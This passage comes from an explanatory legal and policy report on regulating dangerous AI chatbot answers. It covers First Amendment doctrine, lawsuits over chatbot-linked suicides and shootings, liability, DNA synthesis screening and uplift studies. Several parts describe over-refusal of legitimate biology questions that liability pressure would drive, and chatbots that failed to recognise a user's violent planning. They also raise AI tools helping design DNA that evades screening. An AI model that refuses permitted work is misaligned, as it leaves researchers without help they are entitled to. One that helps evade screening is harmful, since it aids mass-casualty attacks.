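Salib still sees limits on what the government may do. People have an interest in listening even to speakers without rights, such as foreigners abroad, and a chatbot can be a tool for producing human speech. He thinks laws that burden these interests should face intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient test. Both sides therefore accept that listeners matter and disagree mainly about how much the government must prove before it limits what listeners can get.

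*Lamont* counts against Salib's argument because the Court rejected even the small burden of returning a postcard, although the sender had no First Amendment rights. But the magazine was political literature, which the First Amendment protects most strongly, and nobody claimed that reading it would help someone carry out a mass poisoning. Barthold also admits that some of the other cases are mixed. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which let a man keep obscene films at home, was partly about privacy.

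Salib's claim about developers has held up less well. Companies still can't predict individual answers, but they can now control quite precisely which subjects their models will discuss, as Anthropic's narrower biology classifiers show. Barthold calls such decisions editorial and relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as expressive. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the same is true when an AI system makes the choices.

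Even if Barthold is right about editorial choices, the argument protects refusals better than dangerous answers. If a company trains its model not to explain how to produce a toxin and the model explains it anyway, the answer doesn't express anything the company wanted to say. Forcing the company to answer toxicology questions would interfere with its choices much more plainly than banning that explanation, which would suppress no message of the company's. The constitutional objection to banning dangerous answers therefore rests almost entirely on users' free-speech rights.

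Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the September panel that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it isn't, so neither extreme is right. Courts may well adopt that view and rule on each kind of answer separately.

### The first rulings on chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first case in which a court had a real chance to decide whether a language model's output is speech. A mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her teenage son killed himself, and the company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output is speech, according to Lyons (2026), *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's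 words, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. The parties then settled, so no higher court reviewed either point.

Both sides have sometimes overstated what the ruling gave them. The judge said the company hadn't yet explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, but she didn't hold that AI answers lack protection. She also let the company invoke its users' rights, which left open the argument that Volokh, Lemley and Henderson consider the better one.

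In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss 41 suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Capriel (2026) reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that a widow suing over a shooting at Florida State University disputes a similar defence. Neither court appears to have ruled on the free-speech defence by early December.

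In April 2026 a San Francisco court ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account suspended. OpenAI cited a Supreme Court decision against barring sex offenders from social media, but the judge didn't consider the First Amendment, according to a Gold Report newsletter, *Big Tech Takes a Surprising Stand for Free Speech*. The order is a weak precedent for wider restrictions because it was an emergency measure about one allegedly dangerous man.

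The most useful ruling of 2026 concerned a New Jersey law that forbids anyone to give unlicensed residents digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, argued that computer code is speech. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that whether code is speech depends on how people use it. Code that a programmer shares to explain an idea can be speech, but the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. The company lost because it hadn't explained what its files expressed. The court has since refused to rehear the case, and Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take it, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

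Under this test, the First Amendment probably covers a chatbot's explanation of why a type of software is vulnerable, because the explanation communicates with a person. A finished program that breaks into computers when someone runs it looks purely functional. A law to stop models from producing working attack software would therefore be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law to stop them from explaining attacks. Instructions for making a toxin are harder to classify because they are ordinary sentences, but a reader may want them only to make the toxin.

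### Dangerous information before chatbots

Even if AI answers are speech, the government can punish some of them. AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* lists defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity as unprotected even when a chatbot produces them. Accurate instructions for making a weapon aren't on the list, and courts have dealt with them case by case.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of "revengeance" at a rally. It held that a state may punish the advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. That test concerns advocacy, and a chatbot that explains how to make a toxin isn't advocating anything. If the test did govern technical answers, hardly any restriction could survive, because someone who learns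 to make a toxin might need months to act on it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes how lower courts have drawn that distinction. They have rejected *Brandenburg* defences from people who taught clients to file fraudulent tax returns, gave a particular person instructions for making illegal drugs, or showed a group how to build bombs for an expected riot. In each case the defendant was helping particular people commit a particular kind of crime, which a company that releases a chatbot to millions of strangers isn't obviously doing.

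*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is the closest American precedent on weapons of mass destruction. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the journalist Howard Morland had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he based his decision on what is now called uplift, because he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop the weapon faster.

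The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court reviewed the order, so it is not binding precedent. The case shows that one judge was willing to suppress a synthesis of largely public facts when the possible harm was large enough, and that an order against one publisher achieves little once others have the information.

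*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) came from a triple murder in Maryland. The hired killer had followed a manual for contract killers, and relatives of the victims sued its publisher, Paladin. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit. But to get an early ruling, Paladin had conceded that it intended the book to help criminals and knew that some would use it. No AI company is likely to concede that about its chatbot, so a plaintiff would have to prove it. The company's refusals and classifiers would be evidence against the claim.

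In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom collectors sued the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after they relied on the book, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. Tone (2026) explains in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the court treated the book's paper and binding as a product but not the ideas in it, and found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks an AI answer deserves the same protection whenever its words would be lawful in a book or from a stranger.

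*Winter* gives weaker support for protecting dangerous knowledge than for protecting ordinary advice. The errors in the mushroom book hurt its own readers, whereas an accurate explanation of a toxin can help a reader hurt other people. The court also distinguished aeronautical charts from books, comparing the charts to a compass because pilots simply follow them. A government lawyer could argue that step-by-step weapons instructions are more like a chart than an encyclopedia. Tone concedes that a court might treat general bomb-making instructions differently from a guide written for a terrorist group targeting a particular building.

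After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, people posted recipes for similar bombs online, and Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching bomb-making. The proposal took three Congresses to become law, as Section 842(p) of Title 18, partly because of the First Amendment. It advanced after a 1997 Justice Department study found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions from reference books and the internet. The department concluded that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous. But it thought Congress could punish teaching that forms part of a crime.

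The statute requires criminal intent or knowledge on the teacher's part, which let Congress act against information it knew to be widely available. An offender can face up to 20 years in prison, and an organisation can be fined $500,000. The statute covers companies and distribution by any means.

The knowledge test gives AI companies a slightly perverse incentive not to read users' conversations. If staff read a worrying one, the company may acquire the knowledge that makes it criminally liable for further lessons. A company that never looks can more easily claim it didn't know, although courts sometimes treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

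Volokh (2004), in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, asked whether courts should recognise a general exception to free-speech protection for information that helps criminals, a question he noted the Supreme Court had never directly addressed. He favoured a narrow exception covering speech to a few people the speaker knows are likely criminals, information with virtually no lawful use, and information that could lead to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if it also has lawful uses. The last category would matter most for AI, because it doesn't depend on what the company knew about the user. The Supreme Court hasn't adopted his proposal.

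### A ban on detailed CBRN instructions

Suppose Congress banned AI companies from giving the public detailed instructions for making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons capable of killing many people. If Salib is right, the law would face intermediate scrutiny at most, and courts would very probably uphold it. If Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are right, it would face strict scrutiny because it singles out answers by their content.

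It would probably survive even then, if Congress drafted it narrowly. Preventing mass death is as compelling an interest as a government can have. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny but upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as using international law. The Court deferred considerably to the government's judgment about national security. But that case involved people working directly with known terrorist groups, and most chatbot users don't.

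Vagueness would be manageable. New Jersey's gun-file law survived a vagueness challenge because it covers only certain digital files that can program a printer to make a firearm or its parts. A CBRN law could likewise define forbidden answers by what a reader could do with them. Close cases would remain, but Krause noted that criminal law handles those by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

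The government would have a harder time explaining why it had singled out chatbots. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not restricted other violent media. A company could ask why its model may not repeat what is in books that a university library lends to anyone. The government would have to prove that a chatbot's explanation adds real danger. Evidence about uplift could therefore determine whether the law is constitutional, as well as whether it is wise.

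Congress could avoid part of this problem by exempting published information, as California's SB 53 does, though this would weaken the law. It could also exempt researchers whose identity and purpose the company has checked. That would narrow the law, but a civil libertarian would point out that a compulsory check before reading resembles the postcard requirement in *Lamont*. A court would probably accept such a check for information about weapons capable of mass killing, but be much more suspicious if the law also covered ordinary pharmacology.

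A law that fined a company for every forbidden answer, however careful the company had been, would put it in the position of the bookseller in *Smith*, and the company would protect itself by blocking lawful answers about biology. The law would be safer from a free-speech challenge if it punished only companies that knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it.

### A ban on "dangerous" answers

A law that simply forbade "dangerous" answers would almost certainly be struck down as unconstitutionally vague. A law is too vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it selectively. Under this one, people couldn't tell whether they were allowed an explanation of how a virus spreads, an answer to a nurse's question about overdoses or a warning about a software flaw. An official who disliked a model's answers about abortion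 pills or protest tactics could also call them dangerous.

This law would be unconstitutional even under Salib's theory. The rule against vagueness comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, so it protects companies whether or not their models' answers are speech. The ban would also fail even intermediate scrutiny, because it would burden far more reading and research than safety required.

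The government might ask a court to weigh the value of each answer against its risk. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of weighing in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), when it struck down a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty. It held that the government can't remove protection from a new category of speech merely by showing that the speech does more harm than good.

### A duty to keep reasonable safeguards

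How courts would treat a duty to keep reasonable safeguards is harder to predict, because the duty might regulate conduct or speech. If a company has to test its model for weapons knowledge, monitor for misuse and fix bypasses it knows about, the law mostly regulates how it runs a risky business. If the company breaks the law whenever its model produces harmful output, a court will probably treat the duty as a content rule, even if the statute labels it differently. A family sued Netflix over a series about a teenager's suicide and tried to base the claim on the company's recommendation algorithm. The court rejected that approach because, as Tone reports, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

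California's new law on children and companion chatbots, SB 1119, may provide the first test of the free-speech case. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm, giving "excessive praise or flattery", or claiming a special understanding of the child. In *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, FIRE asks how anyone could know what counts as excessive or special. This is a good objection to the rule on flattery, but a weaker one to the rule against encouraging a child to commit suicide, which is easier to recognise and which the state has a far stronger reason to prevent.

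For dangerous knowledge, such a duty would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it covered catastrophic harms and judged the company's precautions as a whole. Courts would ask whether the company had tested its model and maintained its classifier, much as they ask whether a chemical plant inspected its valves. Because companies could choose their own methods, the duty would also burden listeners less than a fixed list of forbidden answers. The duty senators were negotiating in September is closer to this model than Canada's bill, parts of which would face serious trouble under the First Amendment.

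A duty to prevent "harm" in general would be much more vulnerable. *Smith* suggests courts would count the resulting over-refusal against the law. A legislature could reduce this risk by naming the harms and protecting companies that followed a published standard in good faith. The standard would then need scrutiny, because an agency could quietly add a list of disfavoured subjects that a court would never have accepted in a statute.

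### European human-rights law

European courts would apply fewer fixed categories to the same laws. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, so listeners can rely on its text instead of a chain of precedents. But the article also lets governments restrict that freedom for reasons including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. A restriction must rest on a law clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and it must be necessary in a democratic society, which the European Court of Human Rights treats mainly as a question of proportionality.

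A narrow ban on detailed CBRN instructions would probably satisfy that test, but a ban on "dangerous" answers would probably be too vague. A duty to keep safeguards has better prospects in Europe than in the United States. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the court allowed Estonia to hold a news website liable for clearly unlawful comments by its readers, even though the site had removed them after a complaint. The court also expects states to take reasonable steps to protect people's lives. A European government could therefore defend a rule on AI answers partly as a way to meet its human-rights obligations, an argument with no real counterpart under the First Amendment.

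## The case for acting elsewhere: lawsuits after harm and control of materials

A government can try to prevent harm from dangerous answers without deciding what an AI model may say. It can let victims sue the AI company afterwards, or require sellers to check who is buying the materials an attacker needs. Supporters of these measures think the answer is the wrong thing to regulate, because a legislature can't easily define a dangerous answer and knowing how to make a pathogen doesn't kill anyone unless someone makes it.

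### What a victim would have to prove

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). A court can examine one conversation and one injury, often with the chat log in evidence, without needing a list of forbidden answers. Any damages go to the victims.

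Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a toxin and the user poisons a neighbour. To win a negligence suit, the neighbour would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. The failure to take reasonable care may be the easiest to prove. A jury could well find that the company acted unreasonably if competitors' models refuse the same question, or if the company switched off a classifier it had promised in its safety framework. Voluntary safeguards may so gradually become the standard by which courts judge the whole industry.

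A duty of care is harder to establish, because American courts don't generally require people to protect strangers from criminals. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on how careful AI developers have to be. The user also shapes what a model does, which makes it harder to decide who should pay.

A product liability claim concerns the product's design more than the company's conduct. Depending on the state, the neighbour would have to show that the chatbot was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that a safer design, such as one with a classifier, was available at reasonable cost. But the claim can succeed only if a chatbot's answer counts as part of a product, and the court in the mushroom encyclopedia case refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product.

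Under either theory, the neighbour must also show that the poisoning probably wouldn't have happened without the answer, so uplift matters here too. Suppose would-be poisoners succeed 20% of the time with a library and 30% of the time with a chatbot. Of 100 who use the chatbot, 30 succeed, but 20 of those would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the answer made the difference in any one poisoning is one in three. Civil courts require proof that this is more likely than not, so all 30 victims could lose their cases even though the chatbot caused 10 of the poisonings. With only these statistics as evidence, a victim wins only if the answer more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. She can strengthen her case by using a chat log to show what the user didn't know before asking.

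The company can also argue that the poisoner's decision to kill was the legal cause of the injury. Courts often accept this argument unless the crime was foreseeable, so the outcome depends heavily on what the user had already typed.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally stops people from suing an online service over information that someone else provided. For example, a victim usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. The law doesn't protect a company that helped create or develop the information.

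Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that AI companies should not have blanket immunity and that the legal analysis depends on how each system works. They distinguish among systems that only quote existing texts, systems that retrieve documents and write from them, and systems trained further on human feedback. A company whose chatbot displayed an unaltered passage from a website would have a fairly good claim to immunity. The claim would be much weaker if the chatbot explained a toxin in new sentences, because nobody else wrote them. The step-by-step explanations that most worry Rauba and colleagues are therefore probably the least protected.

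Safety training might weaken a company's immunity under Section 230, which could discourage companies from doing it. The more a company trains its model on what to say about toxins, the more it looks like a co-author of the answers. Henderson and colleagues urge courts to consider such effects on design. They also warn against broad liability and want the law to reward specific investments in safety. A 2023 Senate bill would have stated that Section 230 doesn't cover generative AI, but Congress didn't pass it.

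### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five others at Florida State University. The family of one of the dead, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. WLRN's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT role* (2026) reports that the accused man had asked ChatGPT about the timing of an attack and the news coverage it might get. The complaint alleges that "any thinking human" would have seen from the conversations as a whole that he was planning to hurt people, and that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to connect those conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find online and did not encourage a crime.

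The alleged defect is a failure to recognise a pattern, and a ban on particular answers would probably not have addressed it. A jury can look at months of messages together, but it knows how they ended, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

Florida brought a separate suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court on June 1, 2026. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The suit covers much more than the shooting, including the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop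 OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The court does not appear to have ruled in the state's case by early December.

In the victims' federal suits, OpenAI told the court in September that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). It has also raised a free-speech defence.

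The reason for a ruling may matter more than who wins. If the court found only that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen this attack, the next victim could argue that a different set of messages made an attack foreseeable. If it held that a chatbot isn't a product, later victims couldn't bring product liability claims over chatbots in that court, and other courts might follow.

### Liability without carelessness

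Some legislators want to make these suits easier to win. New Jersey's bill A5607 would make AI providers liable even if they had taken care. Representative Lori Trahan has released a federal draft with the same principle, Stanciuc reports. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose a milder rule that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities.

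A company that took reasonable precautions owes nothing for the remaining harm under negligence law, but must pay for it under strict liability. Strict liability therefore gives the company a reason to look for precautions that a judge would never have thought to demand, or to keep a model off the market if nothing makes it safe enough. The victim also no longer has to prove carelessness, which may depend on technical evidence that only the company holds. But she would normally still have to prove causation, and strict liability does not change the arithmetic of the 30 poisonings.

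Both kinds of liability also work largely by leading companies to restrict what their models say. As with a vague duty of care, the likely result is over-refusal, because a poisoning victim can sue and a biologist who lost a week to refusals generally can't. Companies still decide which answers are too dangerous to give, but lawsuits push them only towards refusing more.

### A catastrophe larger than the company

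The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company could pay at most $50 billion, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected bill is only $50 million. A safeguard that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million a year but the company's expected bill by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about profit wouldn't buy it. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the company still couldn't pay more than $50 billion.

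A lawyer for the Chabba family noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026). That valuation wouldn't enable OpenAI to pay $1 trillion in damages, because most of it would reflect expected future profits, and investors would abandon those expectations if they learned that the company's model had helped start a pandemic. The victims might also never find out who the attacker was or which model the attacker had used.

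Legislators could require companies to carry insurance, though an insurer can go bankrupt too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases where the company's conduct also risked a catastrophe it could never pay for. The company would then pay part of the penalty while it still has money, but only if a smaller accident happens first.

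Liability can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes. The White House preferred liability to regulation, and on October 9 its AI task force threatened unspecified consequences for developers that failed to report security incidents and fix them. But in November the task force asked federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, because the threat of enforcement might stop companies from sharing important information, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

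### Checking DNA orders

Controlling materials can prevent harm in advance, and nuclear weapons are the best example. *The Progressive* published its article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and no private group has built one since, largely because governments guard the uranium and plutonium. Biology has no equally scarce ingredient, but companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send as text, and they can intervene at that step. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls this the key point for stopping misuse because it is where a digital design becomes physical material.

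In gene synthesis screening, the seller compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks the customer's identity and whether their purpose is legitimate, and it can refuse or report the order. The practice began voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the years after researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002. The first federal guidance, in 2010, was also voluntary. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify.

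On June 3, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and security experts in an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory. A letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) to the White House quotes their warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. AI executives have an obvious interest in a law that regulates another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the open letter, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise it. Careful manufacturers already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't.

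The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5. It requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, verify their customers and keep records for eight years. It also requires benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. It does not cover private buyers, who would probably include any terrorist. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

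The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would close most of that gap. It would have the Commerce Department require screening by everyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals with simulated dangerous orders. Universities with a good record could get faster review, much like trusted access to an AI model, and clearly harmless products could be exempt from customer checks. An organisation that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000. The bill and a similar one in the House were still pending in November, and both will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

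California Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect in January. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), bars companies from making synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that produce it in California, or selling them to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal screening framework and publicly attest that they do. It covers private buyers, and the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation. But laws regulating materials can go out of date too. The statute adopts only the September 2024 version of the framework, which the White House replaced five weeks after Newsom signed, so California's legislature will have to amend the law to catch up.

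US buyers account for around 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, but Mehta and Hopkins think rules for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The European Union is considering mandatory screening with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue. Britain has only voluntary guidance, and China has no national policy, although its large supplier BGI says it screens orders.

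### What DNA screening leaves to AI companies

Screening has an advantage over a chatbot's classifier, because a seller can compare a DNA sequence with a database, whereas a classifier has to infer what a question is for. But Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that list-based screening misses. Regulators have responded by telling suppliers to check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to meet this standard still hadn't appeared in early October, days before the standard was due to apply. A model that refuses to help design sequences that evade screening therefore protects the screening system, and the two measures work better together than either does alone.

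The AI companies seem to agree. Anthropic loosened its biology classifiers two months after its chief executive signed the letter, but it continued to restrict virology and toxicology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks Congress to extend screening to all suppliers, which is compatible with any policy on AI answers. Bessent and Sacks come closer to proposing a replacement for refusals, but they want to replace new regulation, and a company facing lawsuits would still need its models to refuse dangerous requests.

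For most other dangerous subjects, the DNA bills do nothing, and checks on other materials would vary greatly in how much they could achieve.

| Danger | What someone could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons and explosives | Licences for explosives and sales of the most hazardous ingredients | Common chemicals that farms, factories and households buy in large quantities |
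| Shootings | The background of a person buying a gun | Guns that the attacker borrows, steals or already owns |
| Cyberattacks | The identity of people using the most capable AI models | Attackers with an ordinary computer and a model they run themselves |
| Self-harm | Access to some common means of suicide | Means already at home, and the need for a helpful reply during a crisis |

The Florida State University shooting illustrates the gap in firearm controls. According to the complaint, as described by EIN Presswire, the accused man got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. She could presumably have passed any background check.

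## How much danger AI answers add

The harm that a restriction on AI answers can prevent depends on uplift, the help AI gives beyond a search engine, a library or a skilled friend. To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many succeed. Two such experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict. In one, AI more than tripled novices' scores on computer-based biology problems, but in the other it did not significantly help novices in a laboratory.

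### Ratios and differences

Researchers can express uplift as a difference (the success rate with AI minus the rate without it) or as a ratio (the rate with AI divided by the rate without it). Both are correct, but they can give opposite impressions. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Mass-casualty attack | Small attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 0.01% | 40% |
| Success rate with AI | 0.05% | 50% |
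| Ratio | 5 | 1.25 |
| Difference | 0.04 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 10,000 | 2 |
| Extra deaths per attempt | 4 | 0.2 |

Someone describing the mass-casualty attack could truthfully say that AI makes success five times as likely, or that 9,995 out of 10,000 attackers would still fail. Extra deaths per attempt are a better guide for a legislator, and AI adds far more of them to the mass-casualty attack, even though it raises that attack's success rate only slightly. But people attempt small attacks much more often, and if there were more than 20 small attempts for every mass-casualty one, AI would add more deaths in total through the small attacks.

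Success rates also don't measure some of AI's possible effects. An encouraging chatbot might persuade more people to try an attack, and an experiment that assigns everyone the same task can't detect that. AI might speed up an attack or make it deadlier, while a confident wrong answer might ruin one that would otherwise have worked.

Both experiments compared AI with the internet alone, which meant hiding search engines' AI summaries from the comparison group. But a model with restricted outputs would still explain basic biology, so the difference between AI and no AI is probably more than any restriction could prevent.

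### Novices at a computer

In 2024 OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, each asked people to plan parts of a biological attack on paper, some with AI and some with only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. The results were reassuring at the time, but the models tested are now several generations old.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from using AI. The researchers, mainly from the AI testing company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They gave them problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The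 other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

AI raised novices' accuracy roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is somewhat higher because it is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four problem sets where the researchers had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

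AI didn't help on one of the eight sets, a virology design task for which everyone received the most important scientific paper. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper supplied, participants mainly had to read rather than search. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other sets may have come from finding the right material, which fits Bostrom's attention hazard better than the argument that chatbots are dangerous because they explain things. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and the models sometimes refused to help with it.

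The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, a few found some of the questions online, and only ten people answered most of the problem sets. Still, the lower end of the confidence interval is well above 1, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public laboratory trial of uplift between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. Together the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and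 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

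The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result. The same multiplication can turn modest help into a large effect. If AI raised the chance of success on each of three tasks from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three would nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.5%.

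More detailed measures slightly favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little and almost certainly didn't give them a virologist's skills.

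Participants also had an easier job than an attacker would. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and they didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one working process. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, was one of the funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

### Why the two results differ

The most obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires skills that nobody can learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like. People who used AI more were no more likely to grow cells successfully. AI users thought the models were less helpful in the last week than in the second week, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would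 have helped them.

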